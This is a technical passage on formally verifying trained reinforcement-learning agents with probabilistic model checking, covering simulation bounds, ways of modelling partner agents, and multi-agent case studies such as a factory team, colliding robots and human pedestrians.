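| Maze | 51% | 36% | 5 to 11 | 0 |
| Insulin | 37% | 25% | 5 to 11 | 0 |

For Maze and insulin dosing, changing only the grouping changes whether Storm reports a violation. The study of the wheeled robot did not include this sensitivity test, which these two models fail. The k-means graphs are less credible because they preserve the agent's action less often, but even the CAPS graph for insulin dosing preserves it in only 37% of groups.

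Since a graph built from a log can lack important transitions, Le and colleagues also search for violations directly. The search starts from the logged states with the highest estimated risk, pushes them towards regions that the log covers poorly, and runs the policy from there. With a limit of 100 episodes, it flagged 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2.

They then added a shield, which hands control to a more cautious policy whenever the critic's estimate is too high, and built new graphs. Storm found no violations in the new graphs for either task, but the search still flagged 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2, contradicting both of the CAPS graphs that had shown no violations. The other two graphs without violations, both built with k-means, were also contradicted, because the CAPS graphs and the search both found violations by the same agents.

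The scores of 63 and 57 are good reasons to distrust the graphs, but they aren't failure rates. The search records a violation when the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, even if no collision occurs. The search may have just altered the state being judged, and the agent might never reach that state by itself. The critic also estimates risk assuming that the original policy stays in control, so it can flag a state from which the shield would have prevented a collision. A requirement such as P≥0.95 allows some unsafe runs, so even an actual collision wouldn't necessarily violate it. Running the shielded agent from its normal starting states and counting the collisions would have given a failure rate.

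Le and colleagues treat a violation in the graph as certain proof that the policy is unsafe, which is also too strong. The estimated chain for the robot at the wall contains a run in which the robot stays near the wall for one step and then crashes. The real robot never does this, because by then it has turned round. They also prove that their combined method misses an unsafe run with probability at most δ, but the proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a state flagged as high-risk. A graph of recorded transitions can't guarantee this because it may miss some transitions, which is why they added the search.

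### Simulating the policy directly

If the engineer can still run the policy, statistical model checking avoids merged states altogether. It runs the real policy n times, checks the property on each run and reports the share of runs that satisfy it. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if the runs are independent and

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

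| Error ε | Confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra runs, but making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many. The 300 runs in the study of the wheeled robot would give a plain success rate to within 0.078. If the observed share differs from the threshold by more than the margin of error ε, the verdict is satisfied or violated at the stated confidence. Otherwise it is inconclusive. If the true probability equals the threshold, no number of runs is enough to settle the verdict.

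The formula does not include the number of states or the size of the network, so the method suits continuous environments, but it would be a poor choice for a small discrete one. Checking Crazy Climber with a deadline of 100 steps would take about 1.8 million network queries for an error of 0.01, whereas building the exact chain takes one query for each of its 40,960 states.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by simulation. If no run fails, it takes 2,995 runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001, and no number of successful runs shows that it is zero. An estimated chain can help by combining different tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 ordinary runs reach a critical situation, and 10 of 1,000 separate tests that start in such a situation end in a crash. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated crash probability of 0.0001 per run. Direct simulation would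 need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such crash. This seems to me the best argument for estimated chains, but it relies on the test situations resembling the ones that arise in ordinary runs. If the robot starts the tests standing still but reaches the critical situation at full speed in ordinary runs, the estimate is too low.

Simulation also has to stop, so it can't establish a property that has no deadline unless every run reaches a definite end. For the patrol robot at T = 0.1, almost every simulation would end before the first failure. The result also applies only to the starting states that the engineer sampled. Bacci and Parker's bounds cover every state in the start region, including any small cluster of bad states that random sampling would probably miss.

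Finally, every choice in the simulation needs a probability. If a pedestrian might do anything, the engineer has to pick a behaviour for it before the first run, and the confidence level doesn't cover the possibility that a different behaviour would have caused more crashes.

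## Other agents: fixed, worst-case, averaged or left out

The pedestrian who might do anything is one case of a wider problem. When a second agent shares the environment, the next state depends on that agent's action as well. The environment model then needs a probability Tr(s, a, b, s′) that the actions a and b together lead from s to s′, where a is our agent's action and b the partner's. ("Partner" here includes opponents and bystanders.) The modeller can handle the partner in four ways:

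- Fixing the partner's trained policy gives a Markov chain, which moves from s to s′ with probability Σ π₁(a | s) · π₂(b | s) · Tr(s, a, b, s′), summed over all pairs of actions. The chain is exact if the deployed partner really runs policy π₂.
- Leaving the partner's choice open gives an MDP in which every choice belongs to the partner, and the model checker computes the lowest and highest probability over everything the partner might do. If our agent's actions are open too, the model is a stochastic game. The modeller has to list every action the partner could take, but assumes nothing about which one it picks.
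- Averaging replaces π₂(b | s) with the overall share of steps in which the partner takes action b. The result is again a chain, with the partner's moves appearing as noise in the transitions. This assumes that the partner's action is unrelated to what our agent is doing at that moment.
- Leaving the partner out gives a smaller chain and assumes that the partner can't affect the property.

### Two robots and a coin

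Two robots arrive at a narrow crossing at the same moment. A fair coin that both can see tells only the first robot to enter on heads and only the second on tails, and both obey. They collide if both enter, and the requirement allows a collision probability of at most 0.1.

In the joint model, the coin is part of the state and the robots never enter together, so the collision probability is 0. In the averaged model, each robot enters half the time, independently of the other, so they collide with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An unconstrained second robot could enter regardless of the coin and collide whenever the first robot enters, so the maximum probability is 0.5. If the modeller leaves out the second robot, the first has nothing to hit and the probability is 0.

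The last column of the table shows what happens if somebody retrains the second robot and it learns the opposite convention, entering on heads.

| Second robot | Model | Original pair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixed | chain | 0, satisfied | 0.5, violated |
| Averaged | chain | 0.25, violated | 0.25, violated |
| Free choice | MDP | 0 to 0.5, inconclusive | 0 to 0.5, inconclusive |
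| Left out | chain | 0, satisfied | 0, satisfied |

Of the two zeros for the original pair, only the first depends on how both robots behave. It applies only until one of them changes, and rebuilding the chain after the retraining shows that the new pair collides half the time. The second zero comes from a model with no collision state, so it would be the same for any partner, including one that always enters. Rebuilding that model after the retraining therefore gives zero again and misses the collisions.

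The free-choice model gives a sound but loose bound on the collision probability. PRISM would return "false" for P≤0.1 [F collision] on this model, but that isn't evidence that the property fails with the engineer's actual partner agent.

The averaged model is wrong, and it can either overestimate or underestimate the collision probability. It gives 0.25 both for the pair that never collides and for the retrained pair, which collides half the time, because the second robot enters equally often in both. With a limit of 0.3, the retrained pair would wrongly pass. The error arises because the averaged model leaves out the coin. If the modeller recorded separately how often the second robot enters after heads and after tails, the averaged model would become the fixed one.

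Leaving out the coin can even make the free-choice model unsound. Suppose exactly one robot must enter, to avoid both a collision and a standstill. Without the coin in the state, the first robot appears to enter at random, so the two robots take the same action with probability 0.5 whatever the second does. The minimum and maximum probabilities of failure are therefore both 0.5, although the real pair never fails. The free-choice bounds hold only if the state includes every signal the agents share.

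Such signals are common in game theory. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a random public signal. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) illustrates them with three cars at an intersection. A car that gets through without an accident scores 5 and the cars that yield to it score −5, but if every car yields, each scores −10. With two such cars, a coin like the one at the crossing would prevent both the accident and the standstill, and each car would score 0 on average.

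### Checking a trained team

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) extended COOL-MC to build the joint chain for a team of agents. At each step of the search, the tool gives each agent's network the part of the state that the agent can observe, then combines the networks' outputs into one joint action.

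Their largest environment is a factory in which four machines, each with its own agent, must process two jobs in the right order. In 10% of cases, a machine breaks down for a step and delays an operation. The episode ends early if two machines work on the same job at once, an operation comes out of order, or the money runs out. The trained team finishes both jobs with probability 0.58. The probability is 0.22 that two machines work on the same job at once, 0.25 that an operation comes out of order, and 0.004 that the money runs out. These probabilities add up to 0.474, but only 42% of runs fail, so in at least 5% of runs the team makes two kinds of mistake at the same moment.

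A model of one machine without the others would put the probability of a collision at 0, because a collision takes two machines. Training can also hide the problem. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents with separate Q-networks treat one another as part of the environment while they learn. Each network's Q-values are therefore averages over what the partners did during training. They define a coordination failure as a failure caused by incompatible choices, even though each agent acts greedily on its own value estimates. A joint chain can expose such failures because it combines the separately trained policies.

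For the factory, the free-choice model has 10.3 million states and about two billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes. The chains for the trained team have only 9,000 to 12,000 states, but each took 1.4 to 2.3 hours to build and check.

Both models were small enough to check in a second environment, where three trains have to reach their stations and each move fails with probability 0.05. The probability that all the trained trains arrive is 0.99, the maximum over all policies. They are delayed with probability 0.0975, which is exactly the chance of at least one failure in two moves, so these failures may cause all the delays.

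The third environment is a version of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a round table share forks. The episode ends if two agents grab the same fork or one starves. Three trained agents avoid both forever. The researchers also checked the agents with slightly disturbed observations. Many of the factory and train results hardly changed, but the philosophers went from never failing to always failing. A filter meant to clean up the observations restored the other results, but it made the philosophers fail even when their observations were undisturbed. The joint chain includes these filters as well as the networks, so even a harmless-looking addition to one agent's input means the whole team must be checked again.

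### Taking turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) handles agents that act one after another by adding a variable for whose turn it is, and the tool queries only that agent's network. Three agents that collect coins on a 4×4 grid collide with probability 0.36. In the last phase of a Pokémon battle, with five hit points left on each side and no healing, the first agent wins with probability 0.34 and the second with 0.66.

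The first agent's chance against this opponent is 0.34, and a better-trained opponent could lower it. The free-choice model would give the chance against the best possible opponent, but it quickly becomes too large. With 20 hit points and one healing item, it has 31.5 million states, compared with 6,720 for the chain, and runs out of memory. Neither method could handle a whole battle, because building even the chain exceeded the 24-hour limit.

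The largest team in the study has over 100 agents, compared with at most 23 in the free-choice model. They take turns choosing between a safer and a riskier gamble, and the first agent never picks the riskier one. The method can therefore handle many networks, but this example may not test how agents interact. The state records only each agent's health, whose turn it is and whether the game is over. If one agent's gambles don't affect another's health, a model of the first agent alone would give the same probability, and the others could legitimately be left out.

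Turn-taking also changes what a deadline means. With three agents, "within nine steps" allows each only three moves. Agents that are out of the game still use a step to pass the turn, so the remaining agents don't get extra moves before the deadline.

Both studies define a policy as deterministic and, like the original COOL-MC, follow only a network's most probable action. With several agents, this removes the randomness from every agent's behaviour. Suppose the two robots have no coin and each independently enters the crossing with probability 0.4. They collide on the first step with probability 0.16, which violates a limit of 0.1. In this greedy model, both wait forever, so they satisfy the limit but never get across. If retraining raises both probabilities to 0.6, the first-step collision probability becomes 0.36 when the robots sample their actions and 1 in the greedy model.

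When even the chain is too large, testing is an alternative. Agents with a shared reward should predict about the same total reward from the same situation, so if one agent's best Q-value is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of these estimates is wrong. The method in the 2026 study by Gross, Betten and Spieker runs only tests whose starting states show such a gap. In most configurations across four environments, it found more failures than random testing or a genetic search without this filter. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety than a gap is of error, because two robots can both predict a reward of 100 for entering an empty crossing and then collide there.

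### Partners who may do anything

Parker distinguishes turn-based stochastic games, in which each state belongs to one player, from concurrent games, in which all players choose at once without knowing one another's choices. A typical query asks for the highest probability with which some players can reach a goal while the others try to stop them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such queries use rPATL, a logic that extends PCTL with coalitions of players.

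For a turn-based game with two players, value iteration takes the maximum over actions in one player's states and the minimum in the other's. Concurrent games are harder to solve. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes how the PRISM-games extension solves a small game, given by a table of payoffs, in every state at every iteration. The best strategies in a concurrent game may also need randomness, unlike those in turn-based games of this kind.

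Whether the game is concurrent or turn-based can change the verdict. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach each other in a corridor with two lanes, and the robot picks a lane by tossing a private coin. If they choose at the same time, a pedestrian who wants to collide succeeds with probability 0.5. In a turn-based model where the robot moves first, the pedestrian can see the robot's lane and collides with probability 1. A requirement that the collision probability be at most 0.6 holds in the concurrent model but can't be proved with the turn-based one.

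*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) gives an example of the guarantee people want from these models, that a drone reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.95, whatever other aircraft do. It adds intervals for transition probabilities so that the guarantee can still hold when the probabilities estimated from data contain errors. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much computation verification takes when agents also see only part of the state. It restricts the agents to strategies with bounded memory.

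### One team plan, two detection rates

A modeller can also fix part of the team's behaviour and use extreme assumptions for the rest. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) does this for three agents that collect flags in a building with cameras. The full game has about 820 million states, so the paper uses a smaller abstract Markov game with moves such as going from one room to another. A joint plan fixes these moves for the whole team, but each agent still has to learn the individual steps.

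The steps matter because the risk of detection depends on how an agent passes a camera. Between one hall and the neighbouring room, a camera detects an agent with probability 0.18 in direct view, 0.12 in partial view and 0.06 when hidden. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore build two abstract games that differ only in their probabilities. They use Storm to check the safety requirements on the game with the worst-case rates, and they judge performance on the game with the best-case rates.

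They generated 1,000 joint plans, found only one that met all the requirements, and trained networks to follow it. The last column shows averages over five training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes.

| Requirement | Rates | Storm's result for the plan | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 caught: below 0.3 | worst-case | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| Agent 3 caught: below 0.3 | worst-case | 0.176 | 0.052 |
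| Agent 2 reaches the goal: at least 0.8 | best-case | 0.884 | 0.873 |
| All reach the goal: at least 0.8 | best-case | 0.839 | 0.838 |

The choice of rates alone can reverse the verdict here. In the worst-case game, agent 2 gets caught with probability 0.297, so it reaches the goal with probability at most 0.703, below the required 0.8. In the best-case game, the same plan meets the requirement. The trained agents came close to the best case, presumably because they learned to stay hidden, but the best-case result alone didn't guarantee that they would.

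The worst-case game isn't always the worst case for each agent. Suppose agent 3 passes a camera only after agent 2 has got past another one. With the paper's direct-view rates of 0.18 for agent 2's camera and 0.21 for agent 3's, agent 3 gets caught with probability 0.82 × 0.21 = 0.172. If agent 2 stays hidden, it gets past its camera more often, and agent 3's probability of being caught rises to 0.94 × 0.21 = 0.197. With a limit of 0.18, the game would therefore satisfy the requirement even though agent 3 can exceed the limit. An interval model avoids this error by letting the two rates vary separately.

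El Mqirmi and colleagues also prove which properties carry over from an abstract game to the original. Two games related by a form of bisimulation satisfy the same PCTL properties, apart from those that use "next" or a step limit. This exclusion makes sense because one move between rooms can take many real steps. A relaxed version, which lets agents finish their moves at different times, preserves properties that mention only one agent's labels and "eventually" properties of the whole team. But both theorems require the games' probabilities to match. A game in which every crossing has the direct-view rate doesn't match one in which agents can hide, so the worst-case bound needs a separate argument.

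The published definitions again require deterministic policies. During training, a shield blocks any action that departs from the plan. When trained without it, the agents left the plan in 61% of episodes, but their final scores were only slightly lower. The shield is off during the final tests, so the evidence that the finished networks stick to the plan comes from simulation.

(Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, uses the same name, assured multi-agent reinforcement learning, for a separate method. It also derives constraints from an abstract model before training, and includes an extension for reusing earlier learning when that model turns out to be inaccurate.)

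### People as partners

A pedestrian has no network file from which to extract a policy, so Junges, Jansen and colleagues estimate one from experiments in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*. People walking in a virtual environment had to follow a path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. The estimated model has a table of Q-values for each of these tasks. It takes a weighted sum of the Q-values for going left, right or straight on, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

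In the model, the person reacts only to the nearest object of each kind. When two obstacles are equally near, Junges and colleagues leave open which one the person reacts to. The human model is therefore an MDP that mixes estimated probabilities with free choice, and adding a robot makes it a stochastic game. The difference between the minimum and maximum probability shows how much the open choices matter. For a person crossing a 20×20 grid, this difference was large unless the temperature was high.

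A rule for choosing among equally near objects turns the game into an MDP in which only the robot makes decisions. On an 8×8 grid, one robot strategy reaches the other side without a crash with probability 0.92 within 10 steps and 0.93 within 30. For a slower strategy, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.99, so only this one would meet a requirement of 0.95 within 30 steps. Without the rule, the computation takes much longer, and solving the game on an 11×11 grid took 70 hours.

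These probabilities depend on a model of a pedestrian who behaves rather oddly. Most of the simulated people need more than 30 steps to cross the 20×20 grid, because the Q-values reward reaching points along the path but don't penalise walking in circles. They also often walk off the edge, which the tables don't represent. Junges and colleagues found these faults by model checking the human model before relying on it, which is a useful step for any estimated model of another agent.

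The modelled humans either ignore the robot or treat it as a stationary obstacle. Neither version allows for people who try to dodge the robot, who sometimes step into its path as it tries to dodge them. A robot that is safe among people who ignore it could therefore still collide with people who react, even though ignoring the robot seems like a cautious assumption because the robot can't count on anyone getting out of its way.

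### Partners with memory

The robots could also share the crossing without a coin by taking turns, if each remembers who went last. The state has to include what each agent remembers. A chain that leaves out this memory has the same flaw as the averaged model. It treats each robot as entering independently half the time, so it predicts a collision probability of 0.25 per crossing, although the robots never collide.

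*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies agents whose networks carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as memory. All the policies are fixed, but the environment can respond in any of several ways, with no probabilities assigned to them, so a violation shows only that failure is possible.

Their multi-agent test has two or four agents that must spread out over the same number of landmarks, starting from anywhere in a square. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. The deadlines went up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the deadline, even though the networks had only two layers of eight neurons. They also proved that the general problem is undecidable without a time limit, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. Marzari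 and colleagues still listed multi-agent systems among the open challenges in 2026.

### Fixed partners or free ones

Fixing the partners is most justified when one operator trains, deploys and updates the whole team together. The 0.22 probability that two machines collide then describes the factory as it will run. A free-choice model would let the other three machines choose actions that cause collisions. The maximum collision probability would then probably be close to 1, which the operator could predict without a model checker.

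The free-choice model is better when the partners belong to somebody else, are updated separately or are people. Its result stays valid when the partners' behaviour changes, and it can prove safety if the design doesn't depend on cooperation. For example, if a barrier physically admits only one robot to the crossing, the maximum collision probability is 0, even after somebody retrains the second robot. But if safety depends on both robots reading the coin in the same way, the result will be inconclusive, because the model allows the partner to ignore the coin.

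A limit on how badly the partner may behave is often more useful than either extreme. If the second robot enters on heads with probability at most m, the collision probability is at most 0.5m, so the limit of 0.1 holds if m is at most 0.2. After retraining, the engineer only has to check the new value of m, not rebuild the joint model. The condition becomes stricter if the robots meet more often. To keep the probability of any collision in ten independent crossings below 0.1, m can be at most about 0.02. Parker notes that progress on such assume-guarantee methods is still limited in probabilistic model checking, so for larger systems engineers mostly have to work out these conditions by hand.
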